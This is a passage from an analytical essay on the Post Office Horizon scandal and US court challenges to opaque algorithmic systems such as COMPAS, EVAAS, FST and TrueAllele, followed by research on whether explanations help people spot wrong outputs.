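They recommended the second, and the Post Office adopted it without telling the branches that a bug was responsible.

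In 2019 the judge asked both sides when the Post Office had told postmasters about the Callendar Square and Dalmellington faults. The Post Office replied that telling them would have been unnecessary and inappropriate. It could easily have told them through its newspaper for branches or a pop-up message on their terminals. Torstein Godeseth, a Fujitsu architect who gave evidence for the Post Office, said there had been a fear that postmasters would use the mismatch fault to defraud it. That was a reason to keep quiet for the few weeks until the fix was ready, but not afterwards.

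### Remote access and the edited statements

A postmaster with an unexplained loss would want to know whether anyone else could change the branch's accounts. The Post Office had long denied that anyone could do so without the postmaster's knowledge, but Fujitsu's support centre could insert transactions into a branch's records through a central server. Richard Roll, who worked there from 2001 to 2004, said so publicly in 2015 and then in a witness statement for the group claim.

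Stephen Parker, the head of the support centre, replied in a November 2018 statement that Roll's account was "inaccurate and misleading". He corrected this in two further statements, and accepted under cross-examination that he had known about the power when he signed the first. Parker's team had also searched its tickets to count how often staff had inserted transactions, but left out "RiposteImport", one of the commands used to insert them. A colleague ran the search with that term only after the trial had begun.

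Post Office and Fujitsu staff had been shaping evidence for much longer. In 2006 the Post Office was prosecuting Noel Thomas, a postmaster on Anglesey. Gareth Jenkins, a senior Fujitsu engineer, drafted a statement that attributed some odd entries to "system failure". A Post Office employee objected that the phrase might support a claim that Horizon was to blame, and the final version omitted the phrase. Thomas went to prison. In 2024 Fujitsu's European chief executive, Paul Patterson, told the public inquiry that it was shameful that witness statements had left out faults the company knew about.

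These edits mattered because a court could learn about the faults only from Fujitsu's statements, and the people who edited those statements had an interest in winning.

### How English law came to presume that computers work

English criminal courts once required proof that computer records were reliable. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party relying on a computer record had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made it inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any malfunction had not affected the record.

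In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, consulted on whether to keep this test. The Post Office, which brought its own prosecutions, replied that the test was too strict and could hamper them. It suggested presuming that a machine was working properly and leaving the defence to argue otherwise. The letter has become notorious, but it was one of many responses, and the Post Office wrote it four years before Horizon reached the branches.

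The Commission recommended repealing section 69 in 1997. It reasoned that certifying complex systems was becoming impractical, and that most computer errors are either obvious or caused by typing in wrong data. The Dalmellington fault was a software error that looked like a typing mistake at most branches, so it fits neither description. Parliament's repeal took effect in April 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon.

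Courts also presumed that computers were reliable, a rule on which ministers began consulting in 2025. A defendant need only point to some evidence that the computer may have been faulty, and the prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that it was working. But for a postmaster, that evidence was mostly in Fujitsu's log. The prosecution's duty to disclose anything that might undermine its case was supposed to get such evidence to defendants. That depended on the Post Office, which was the prosecutor, the alleged victim and Fujitsu's customer, looking for reasons to doubt its own system.

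Section 69 probably would not have prevented the wrongful convictions. In 1993 the House of Lords let a store detective vouch for a shop's tills under the section, so a Fujitsu employee could probably have vouched for Horizon. Fujitsu's witnesses kept using wording very close to section 69's for years after its repeal. While the section was in force, the Post Office also won convictions with figures from Capture, an earlier accounting program whose reliability has since come before the Court of Appeal. The section made someone state that the computer had worked, but it gave the defence no way to check.

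### Castleton, 2007

Lee Castleton and his wife bought a post office in Bridlington, Yorkshire, in July 2003. Early the next year Horizon began to show losses, which reached about £26,000 within three months. He rang the helplines dozens of times. The Post Office suspended him and sued for the money.

Castleton could not afford lawyers for the trial and represented himself. The judge held that because Castleton was the Post Office's agent and had signed the accounts, he had to prove them wrong. This burden came from a rule about agents' accounts rather than the presumption about computers, but it put him in the same position. Chambers, the support centre engineer, testified that she had found no sign of a fault in Horizon at his branch. Castleton had no evidence to counter hers, and in January 2007 the judge concluded that the losses were real. Castleton had to pay costs of about £321,000,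 some twelve times the sum in dispute, and went bankrupt.

In February 2006, ten months before she gave evidence, Chambers wrote in an email that the problem behind the Callendar Square fault had "been around for years", and that the supplier said it had finally done something about the problem. There is no evidence that this fault caused Castleton's losses, and Chambers may have believed her testimony about his branch. But unlike Chambers, Castleton could not search the log for faults that matched his symptoms. The main proof against him had become a signed account that he could not check.

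The Post Office's solicitors recorded at the time that the case was meant to defend Horizon and deter other postmasters from making similar claims, rather than to recover the money. The ruling was useful for this because it was a High Court judgment in Horizon's favour, although no lawyer had argued the other side.

### Misra, 2010

Seema Misra ran the post office at West Byfleet in Surrey from 2005 until 2008, when auditors found a shortfall of more than £74,000. She denied theft but admitted false accounting, because she had signed off figures she knew did not match the cash. Unlike Castleton, she had lawyers and an expert, Charles McLachlan.

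To examine Horizon itself, McLachlan asked in early 2010 for access to a place where errors seemed to be reproducible, and to the Post Office's accounting centre in Chesterfield, to see how it reconciled branch figures and issued corrections. He also asked for the known error logs, the requests for changes to the system and the notes on new releases, to find out which problems Fujitsu had needed to fix. The Post Office provided some of the transaction data for her branch, but not the logs. Judges refused the defence's applications to stop the case over this lack of disclosure.

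So McLachlan could only suggest hypothetical problems, and Jenkins, who gave evidence for the prosecution, could rule them out one by one. The defence did know about the Callendar Square fault, but Jenkins said that Fujitsu had fixed it in 2006 and that he saw no sign of it at West Byfleet. Fraser later found that the effects of the underlying problem had lasted until 2010.

In his summing-up, the judge told the jury that there was no direct evidence that Misra had taken any money, but asked whether they accepted that Horizon was a tried and tested system, in use at thousands of branches for years. The jury convicted her of theft on 21 October 2010, and the judge later sent her to prison when she was eight weeks pregnant.

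Horizon's general record was a poor guide to her case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12,000 branches each produce 12 statements a year, or 144,000 in all. If a fault creates a large false shortfall in one statement in 10,000, Horizon gets 99.99% of statements right and still produces about 14 false shortfalls a year. If thefts also cause 14 large shortfalls a year, about half of the people suspected over large shortfalls are innocent. The jury needed the fault records to judge how often large unexplained shortfalls came from the software. In 2019 a Post Office executive was still saying that the user was at fault in 99 cases out of 100, and Fraser did not know where the executive had got the figure.

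Jenkins wrote a note on the receipts and payments mismatch on 29 September 2010, less than two weeks before Misra's trial began. Evidence to the public inquiry showed that a Post Office lawyer received it before the trial. The mismatch affected a version of Horizon that the Post Office introduced after Misra had left, so it cannot have caused her losses. It was still a recent example of Horizon failing to show a branch a discrepancy, but the jury never heard about it. After the verdict, the same lawyer wrote to colleagues that he hoped the case would dissuade others from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

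### What changed in Bates v Post Office

Alan Bates lost his branch in Wales in 2003 after refusing to accept Horizon's shortfalls, and in 2009 he founded the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance. The group claim that followed had 555 claimants. Therium, which funds lawsuits in return for a share of the proceeds, financed it, so the claimants could hire specialist lawyers and an expert for a case that took years. Castleton could not have done that in a dispute over £26,000.

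In March 2019 Fraser gave his judgment on the contracts. He held that the Post Office could not treat a branch's monthly statement as an agreed account when the postmaster disputed a shortfall. This ruling undid the reasoning that had defeated Castleton. Later that month, with the trial about Horizon under way, the Post Office applied to have him removed for bias, and failed.

The dispute over the known error log lasted more than three years:

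- In April 2016 the claimants' solicitors asked for it by name. The Post Office's solicitors replied that such documents, "if they exist", were not relevant.
- In October 2016 they accepted that it existed but still said that it was irrelevant.
- In July 2017 the Post Office said that the log belonged to Fujitsu and dealt with minor issues that could not affect branch accounts.
- At a hearing in October 2017 its barrister called the log "a complete red herring", and mentioned a printer that needed a kick to make it work. He also proposed a compromise, under which the experts would inspect it.

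Jason Coyne, the claimants' expert, went to Fujitsu's premises and read the log. Its entries referred to the tickets, so the claimants requested those too. The Post Office handed over more than 218,000 of them in September 2018, two weeks before the experts' reports were due. Another 5,000 log entries arrived in October 2019, after the trial had ended. The Post Office eventually conceded that the log had been within its control. Its contract with Fujitsu entitled it to the records, and Fraser thought it was almost impossible to argue otherwise.

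The Post Office blamed Fujitsu for what it had told the court about the known error log, and the judge accepted that Fujitsu had described the log to the Post Office very inaccurately. But Misra's expert had asked for known error logs in 2010, so the Post Office had good reason to know about them six years before its solicitors questioned whether they existed.

Coyne and his team looked at about 7,500 log entries and tickets, almost ten times as many as the Post Office's expert, Robert Worden. Worden started from Horizon's design, estimated how often its safeguards would fail, and concluded that bugs had not caused the claimants' shortfalls. The judge rejected his statistics because they rested on invalid assumptions. Worden had also insisted that Roll could not have changed accounts without the postmaster knowing, even after Fujitsu's witnesses conceded that this was possible.

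Roll remembered doing what Fujitsu said was impossible, which the documents did not make obvious. According to Fraser, Fujitsu's witnesses changed their evidence largely because of Roll. The log and tickets were more important as evidence of the faults themselves. Fraser wrote that if the court had accepted Fujitsu's description of the log, neither he nor the experts would have known the extent of the bugs.

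The Post Office agreed to pay £57.75 million in December 2019, a few days before the judgment came out. Legal and funding costs took about £46 million of this, or roughly £83,000 per claimant. That left each with around £20,000, so many were still out of pocket despite winning.

### From the first reports to the quashed convictions

The trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven postmasters in May 2009, more than a year before Misra's trial. The BBC broadcast a documentary in February 2011. In response, Fujitsu staff prepared a note on the receipts and payments mismatch, but the Post Office did not publicly acknowledge the fault until later.

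In 2012 the Post Office hired Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants, to investigate. Its interim report of July 2013 described two of the faults. That same month Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that Jenkins had failed in his duty as an expert witness by not telling courts about faults he knew of. Jenkins later told the public inquiry that nobody had properly explained those duties to him. The Post Office largely stopped prosecuting, but it did not disclose Clarke's advice to the people it had already convicted. It set up a mediation scheme in 2013 and closed it in March 2015. Some branches in the scheme had been affected by the Dalmellington fault, which nobody had yet identified.

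The group judgment came from a civil court, so it did not overturn any convictions. A Crown Court quashed six in December 2020. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 more, including Misra's, and upheld three because Horizon's figures had not been essential to those prosecutions. In the 39 successful appeals, it found that the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose had made the trials unfair, and that prosecuting at all had been an affront to justice. It did not need to decide what had caused each shortfall.

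By early 2024 courts had quashed only about a hundred of more than 900 convictions. At that rate the rest would have taken decades, and a television drama about Bates had made the delay a political embarrassment. In May 2024, 15 years after the first press reports, Parliament quashed the remaining eligible convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland in a single Act. Scotland passed its own soon afterwards.

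### Explanation or access?

The logs were of little use to anyone who could not interpret them. The judge could not have found the Dalmellington fault in 218,000 tickets without Coyne to connect them and Godeseth to confirm how the fault worked. This is the best argument that explanation was decisive. It also shows why disclosed documents alone would not have saved Castleton, who had no expert.

By 2010, years before the group claim, Fujitsu's engineers had written down many of the explanations for Horizon's faults. McLachlan asked for the logs that year. He had the expertise but was refused the records, and Misra lost. Coyne, who had similar expertise, got the records, and the claimants won. Access was not the only difference, because the claimants in 2019 also had Roll's evidence and much more money, and they did not have to persuade a jury. Still, the Post Office resisted giving access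 to the records in both cases. The experts in 2019 worked mainly from the log and the tickets, and the trial did not depend on anyone understanding the whole of Horizon.

Explaining the faults one at a time could even help the Post Office. Its lawyers gave each fault a cause, a period and a fix, and argued that the Post Office had corrected its effects "in the ordinary course". The claimants' barrister responded with examples, spanning 18 years, of amounts doubling for no good reason. In 2000 a discrepancy of £6,343.07 became £12,686.14. In 2018 a delivery of foreign currency worth £6,219.81 appeared in a branch's accounts as £12,439.62. The Post Office's barrister objected that these were "individual instances of individual problems", and he was probably right that they had different causes. Fraser thought the causes mattered less than the pattern. A correct explanation of one incident would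 not have shown a postmaster that pattern.

A much simpler explanation would have helped some postmasters. In 2010 the Post Office could have told every branch that Horizon sometimes recorded the same pouch twice, and how to check for it. Anyone whose accounts were short by the exact value of a recent delivery would then have known what to tell the helpline. One postmaster had that problem in 2004, when a duplicated transfer left him £22,290 short. The Post Office took two months to correct the error, and nothing in the record suggests that it told him a bug had caused it.

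## Have systems that nobody could explain been harder to overturn?

Horizon's postmasters needed records that Fujitsu had. People in the United States have had similar trouble with software whose makers treat its workings as trade secrets, and sometimes the officials using it could not see them either. Many of these systems also produced statistical scores, so critics could not expose a mistake in one sentence, as they could with Robodebt. If explainable software is easier to challenge, these systems should have been much harder to overturn. Some were, but courts ruled against others because the people affected could not find out how they worked.

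### Loomis and the risk score

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included an assessment by COMPAS, a program that the company Northpointe designed to help corrections staff plan supervision and treatment. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to compare him with a larger group, and scores him from one to ten on his risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. Loomis was rated high risk on all three. The judge mentioned this when he ruled out probation, and imposed a total of six years of confinement and five of supervision.

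Northpointe does not disclose how COMPAS weighs the answers. Loomis argued that he therefore could not check whether the judge had sentenced him on accurate information, and that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He relied partly on *Gardner v. Florida*, in which the US Supreme Court found a death sentence unfair because the judge had used a report that the defence had not seen.

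No justice accepted the comparison. The Wisconsin Supreme Court said in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) that Loomis had seen the same scores as the judge and could argue that other information contradicted them. He could also check the 21 questions and answers in the report, including his 12 previous arrests.

Checking the answers would reveal a typing error, but not whether the program weighted the answers badly. The court quoted a warning from the state's corrections department that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a record of failing on supervision will score medium or high for violence even without any violent offence. Every answer about that person could be correct. A Robodebt recipient could refute a debt with a payslip, but a defendant has no document that disproves a prediction about future crimes. To show that the score is wrong, the defendant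 has to challenge how the program produced it.

Loomis and the state disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed it treated gender as a cause of crime, while the state said it only compared men with other men. The court held that using gender made the scores more accurate, without deciding which account was right. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and got few answers. The court had also refused, without comment, a brief that Northpointe offered on the tool's history and accuracy.

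Loomis also lost because his judge said at a later hearing that he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that the defence would not have contested the sentence if the judge had imposed it without the score. The court told judges not to use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required presentence reports to warn that the method is secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised questions about racial bias. These warnings may make judges more sceptical, but they do not help a defendant show that his own score is wrong. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

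Outsiders could test COMPAS as a whole despite its secrecy. The news organisation ProPublica analysed data on 10,000 defendants in Florida and reported that black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated as higher risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis. Abrahamson cited another study, in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. These studies did not need the code, but they could not show whether Loomis's own score was wrong.

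### Houston's teachers and the right to check a score

Houston's school district began rating teachers in 2011 with EVAAS, a statistical model licensed from the software company SAS. It compares the test-score growth of a teacher's pupils with the state average for the same grade or course. It then divides the difference by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, and sorts teachers into five bands, the lowest of which is for scores below −2.

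Suppose, with invented figures, that a teacher's pupils grew 3 points less than average. With a standard error of 1.4, her index is −2.14, which puts her in the lowest band. With a standard error of 1.6, it is −1.88, and she moves up a band. A small mistake in the standard error could therefore change her rating.

The district used a cut-off of −2 to rate teachers ineffective, and wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers with that rating. Between 20% and 25% of them left in each of the three school years from 2011 to 2014. The teachers' union and a group of its members sued in 2014.

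In his *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) for the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, Judge Stephen Smith found that SAS withheld its code from both the school district and the teachers, and that the district never checked the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher would. The district had also told teachers that it could not correct one score without paying for a new analysis of the entire district, which might change everyone else's results.

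Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. Their urine samples could not be retested because they no longer existed, and an appeals court held that this denied the controllers due process. Smith decided that the teachers were in the same position. He did not order SAS to reveal anything. He reasoned that if the district wanted to dismiss teachers using secret algorithms that the teachers could not check, the proper remedy was to overturn its policy.

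The teachers did not have to prove that any score was wrong, because Smith was concerned only with whether they could check that SAS had calculated the scores correctly, using the right data and its own formula. They lost on the separate question of whether a correct score measured good teaching. They argued that the scores were biased and unstable and had no rational connection with effective teaching, but Smith replied that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". They also argued that the standard was too vague, but he held that a definite rule does not become vague because it is unfair or prone to error.

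This makes Houston close to a controlled comparison, because the same judge considered different objections to the same system. If the district had instead published a crude formula, such as ranking teachers by the average rise in their pupils' marks, the arguments about fairness and vagueness would probably still have failed, and the teachers could no longer have complained of secrecy. They could have checked their own figures, but a badly chosen formula, correctly applied, might well have survived longer than EVAAS.

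The ruling has limited authority because Smith refused to dismiss the due process claim but never issued a final judgment on it. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reported that the district settled in October 2017, paying $237,000 in legal fees and agreeing to stop using the system. The union's national body, the American Federation of Teachers, said this ended value-added dismissals in Houston because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

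### Idaho and Arkansas: what a better notice is worth

Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities who live at home a yearly budget for their care. *K W et al v. Armstrong et al*, from the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, describes how contractors assess each person and the state's software turns the assessment into a budget. In July 2011 the state changed the variables, weights and constant in the calculation, and many budgets fell, according to a case summary by the legal research service Midpage. The state's notices gave the new amount but no reason for the cut.

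The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho's *Class Action Complaint* alleged that some budgets fell by as much as 42% and that the department described its methods as "secrets". A calculation made up of variables, weights and a constant sounds like a weighted sum, which a spreadsheet could reproduce. If so, the tool was hard to challenge only because the department would not disclose it.

In 2015, the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that such notices must give the reasons for a cut, according to Willamette Law Online's summary, *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015). The following year, District Judge Lynn Winmill held that the department "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", as quoted in the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*. He ordered it to develop substantial new safeguards.

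The court approved a settlement in 2016 that required Idaho to build a new system. Eight years later it appointed a special master, an official who oversees compliance, to speed up the work. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state has still not put a fair system in place. Idaho also considered a commercial assessment tool whose publisher bars recipients from reading the manual. The ACLU of Idaho reports that a judge ruled that keeping the manual from people throughout their appeals was "antithetical to principles of due process". The plaintiffs established a lasting principle that people must be able to see the method, but getting a working replacement has been much harder.

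In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person on Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) would receive. In January 2016 the state replaced their judgment with an algorithm that sorts people into "resource utilization groups" based on their diagnosis and their answers to questions. Most recipients qualify for fewer than 40 hours a week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. Some sued, alleging that the switch had cut their hours by an average of 43%.

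Their lawyers attacked the way the state had introduced the algorithm:

- In November 2016 a federal judge ruled that the state had not given adequate notice of the change, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016), an account by the recipients' lawyers.
- A year later the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the new rule, as Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) records.
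- On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the algorithm until the state had properly adopted rules allowing it.

The department had an emergency rule in place the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Griffen held the department in contempt for carrying on. The state's Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding 5–2 in April 2019 because the emergency rule had satisfied his order, the newspaper's *Justices overturn contempt of court order* reported. Its *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care* reported that when a legislative panel cleared the rules to bring back the algorithm, the chairman told disabled people in the room that it was "not the system we want". The recipients had won because the state had not given the public proper notice of the algorithm, and it could fix that without changing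 anyone's hours of care.

### Two DNA programs

New York City's crime laboratory wrote a program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), to estimate how likely it was that a suspect's DNA was in a sample from several people. Police and prosecutors used it in about 1,350 cases between 2011 and 2017, according to ProPublica. For years the laboratory successfully opposed defence lawyers who asked courts for the source code. In 2016, in the case of Kevin Johnson, Judge Valerie Caproni became the first judge to order the laboratory to disclose it. According to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*, she held that the code would be relevant to a hearing on whether a jury could hear the evidence.

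Nathan Adams, an expert for the defence, found a function in the code that discarded data under certain circumstances, although the laboratory had described a different method in testimony, journal articles and conference talks (*Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System*). The flaw tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021). A defendant who studied the published papers would have learned a method that the program did not follow, and that explanation was available for years before Adams could show that it was wrong.

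ProPublica then persuaded Caproni to unseal the code in 2017, and published it. The laboratory had already phased out FST, so publication cannot have ended its use. A defence lawyer who had sought the code for years said that everyone with an FST report could now find out how inaccurate it was (ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*). Each of them still had to find an expert and reopen their own case.

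New Jersey prosecutors used TrueAllele, a commercial DNA analysis program made by Cybergenetics, against Corey Pickett, whom they accused of firing into a crowd and killing one person. DNA from two guns and a ski mask was unsuitable for traditional analysis, but TrueAllele linked Pickett to the mask and one of the guns. The Associated Press (2021) reports that a trial judge refused his lawyers the source code after a Cybergenetics founder testified that it was a trade secret. Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* reports that courts in other states had also protected the code.

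In February 2021 an appeals court disagreed and allowed an independent expert to examine the code before the hearing on whether the evidence was admissible (*Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case*, 2021, by Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic, which supported Pickett's side). Judge Fasciale cited case studies of software errors and wrote that "fundamental due process and fairness demand access". The extent of access also matters. The Markup reports that defence experts were at first limited to taking notes with pen and paper, but later won an electronic copy that they could run and test.

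One objection to the Pickett ruling is that reading code is an indirect way to find out whether a program works. Laboratories can instead run the program on samples whose contributors they already know and measure how often it is right, which is better evidence of average accuracy. But those samples may not trigger a fault that appears only under certain circumstances, like FST's. The ruling gave the defence a chance to look for an error in TrueAllele but did not establish that there was one.

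### MiDAS and nH Predict

Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud, MiDAS, falls between Robodebt and the secret statistical tools. It was rule-based, but the people it accused did not know how it had reached its conclusion. The State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) acknowledges that the system falsely accused thousands of workers of fraud and that the state seized their wages and tax refunds. The failures lasted about two years, according to the Detroit Free Press' *Thousands of unemployed in Michigan wrongly accused of fraud can seek cash* (2022).

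The lawsuit went on for much longer, and the main disputes were about when people had to sue and whether they could claim damages at all. Software that was easier to explain would not have shortened any of them. In 2019 Michigan's Supreme Court limited the class to people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015. In 2022 it ruled four to three that workers could seek damages for a breach of their constitutional right to due process. That ruling affected about 40,000 people, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022), but the settlement covered only about 3,000. They shared $20 million, an average of roughly $6,700 each, after a court approved the settlement in January 2024 (Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

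The case over the AI program nH Predict is still going on. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026), patients allege that the insurer UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used the program to deny care that their insurance covered after a hospital stay. The patients had Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal health insurance for older people.

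In February 2025 a judge let some of the claims go ahead. These claims rest on UnitedHealth's coverage documents, in which the company promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). To win, the patients must show that the program made the decisions, but they don't have to show how it reached them.

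UnitedHealth tried to limit the exchange of evidence at first to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named patients' cases. The judge refused in September 2025, and on 9 March 2026 the court ordered broad disclosure about the company's use of algorithms (ArentFox Schiff, *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*). By August the parties were arguing over UnitedHealth's late attempt to add a defence based on the filed-rate rule, which bars courts from reopening prices lodged with a regulator (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026)). Almost three years after the suit began, they were still preparing for a decision on whether it could proceed as a class action.

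### Ten systems side by side

| System | Who could see inside | How the problem came to light | Ground that succeeded | Time in use | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Two departments | Recipients' pay records and tribunal cases | No evidence for the debt | 2015–2019 | Whole scheme ended, averaged debts reduced to zero |
| Horizon | Fujitsu, and the Post Office in part | Postmasters' complaints, then fault logs and a former engineer | Contract law, then unfair trials | From 1999 | Convictions quashed singly, then by Acts of Parliament and the Scottish Parliament |
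| MiDAS | Not the workers it accused | The state seized wages and tax refunds | Due process | About two years of failures | $20 million for about 3,000 people |
| COMPAS | Northpointe | Outside studies of many scores | None | Statewide in Wisconsin from 2012 | Warnings in presentence reports |
| Houston's EVAAS | SAS | Nobody proved a score wrong | Due process, because teachers could not check scores | 2011–2015 | District stopped using it |
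| Idaho's budget tool | State department | Budgets fell without explanation | Due process and Medicaid notice rules | Changed in 2011, ruled unlawful in 2016 | Court ordered a replacement, unfinished in 2024 |
| Arkansas's care algorithm | Recipients lacked proper notice | Care hours fell | Inadequate notice | From 2016 | Barred in 2018, restored within a week |
| FST | New York's crime laboratory | Defence expert read the code | Code was relevant to an admissibility hearing | 2011–2017 | Phased out, past cases left to defendants |
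| TrueAllele | Cybergenetics | Nobody proved an error | Due process, for access to code | In use when the court ruled in 2021 | Access for one defendant's expert |
| nH Predict | UnitedHealth and naviHealth | Patients lost coverage | None yet, contract claims continue | Suit began in 2023 | Nothing yet |

The opaque systems did not consistently run longer before being successfully challenged in court. Arkansas's algorithm ran for about ten months before a federal judge ruled against the state, compared with just over four years for Robodebt, about five for FST, more than five for Houston's ratings and about 20 for Horizon. The comparison is rough, since the FST ruling only gave the defence the code, while the Amato judgment declared a Robodebt debt unlawful.

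Secrecy and complexity also have different legal effects. The due process argument in Idaho succeeded against a formula that was probably simple. An American agency that sent out Robodebt's letters could have faced much the same complaint, because even a method that fits in one sentence doesn't explain a decision to people who haven't been told the method. Disclosing the method removes that argument. If an agency publishes a bad rule and applies it correctly, people are left to argue that the rule is unlawful, as Robodebt's averaging was, or irrational, an argument that Houston's teachers made and lost.

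### Why Houston's teachers won and Loomis lost

Houston and Wisconsin both relied on secret scores, and officials in each place claimed that the score was only one factor. The Houston district argued that a hearing officer was free to disregard it. Smith did not believe this, since the school board had set targets for removing people with low scores. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the sentencing judge's assurance that COMPAS had not affected the result. Smith cited Loomis in a footnote as a case about a score that did not determine the outcome.

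An institution can therefore protect an opaque system by keeping a person formally in charge of the decision. A challenger then needs evidence of how officials used the output, such as Houston's targets. Loomis had only the judge's remarks at sentencing, which the judge could later reinterpret. The nH Predict case may also depend on such evidence, because UnitedHealth promised that physicians would decide.

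The challenges also differed in form. The teachers wanted to end a policy, so it was enough to show a general problem with checking scores. Loomis wanted to be resentenced, so it mattered whether his score had affected the outcome. Defendants did better where the system's output was the evidence, as with FST and TrueAllele, and judges in both cases recognized that an expert needed to examine the code.

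### What the lawsuits leave out

Ten systems are too few for a reliable comparison, and these came to public attention because somebody sued. A union with more than 6,100 members backed the challengers in Houston, and the ACLU backed those in Idaho. A person without such help may never find a lawyer willing to challenge a secret system, in which case there is no judgment to include in the comparison.

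Counting only court judgments could be misleading, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are 100 flawed systems that anyone can understand and 100 that are secret. Lawyers challenge 20 of the understandable systems and win 10 cases. They challenge only the five most vulnerable secret systems and win four. Challengers win 80% of the cases against secret systems and 50% of the others, but courts have overturned 10% of the understandable systems and only 4% of the secret ones. Nobody knows the real numbers, so the victories in Houston and Idaho show that challengers can win by arguing that a system is opaque, but not that opacity makes a flawed system more likely to be overturned.

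All eight of the opaque or intermediate systems are also American. Postmasters and Robodebt recipients could not invoke the US Constitution, and even in the United States the constitutional argument applies only when a state takes away liberty or property. Houston's teachers could use it because they had a legal right to keep their jobs. The patients suing UnitedHealth, a private company, are relying on its contracts.

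These courts also did not have to rule on a system that its own maker could not explain. SAS and Northpointe kept their methods secret, which implies that they could have explained them. In the Houston case, Smith asked whether teachers could verify that the vendor had calculated their scores correctly. A neural network might pass that test even if its own developer could not explain its ratings, because an expert with the model and the data could run it again and check that it gave the same score.

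## Does an explanation help people notice that an output is wrong?

Houston's teachers wanted to see how SAS calculated their scores, and Seema Misra's expert wanted Fujitsu's error logs. Both hoped that seeing how a system worked would expose its mistakes. Researchers have tested this by giving people advice from software, explaining the advice to some of them, and counting how often each group accepts a wrong answer. On average the explanations have made little difference, and in several experiments they made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

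### The one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Some participants saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw its formula, which in its simplest version was a constant plus $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

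Participants who saw the simple formula were much better at guessing what the model would predict. A later apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model ignored the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to its price. Participants who could see the formula gave estimates closer to this inflated price than those who could not, even though the formula showed that each bathroom added $350,000. The result held in a second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

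The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. Two further experiments support this:

- When participants priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes about as well as everyone else.
- When a message on the screen warned that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, participants corrected the price more, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at it.

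The warning identified which apartment people should be suspicious of, but did not explain the model. Casual workers needed a similar warning about averaging.

Transparency did help the researchers. They could see from the formula that the model overvalued bathrooms, and they used this to choose the odd apartments. They note that this weakness would have been harder to find in a black box. But the same formula hindered people who had an apartment to price, and an official with a pile of cases is more like them than like the researchers.

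### Explanations that persuade

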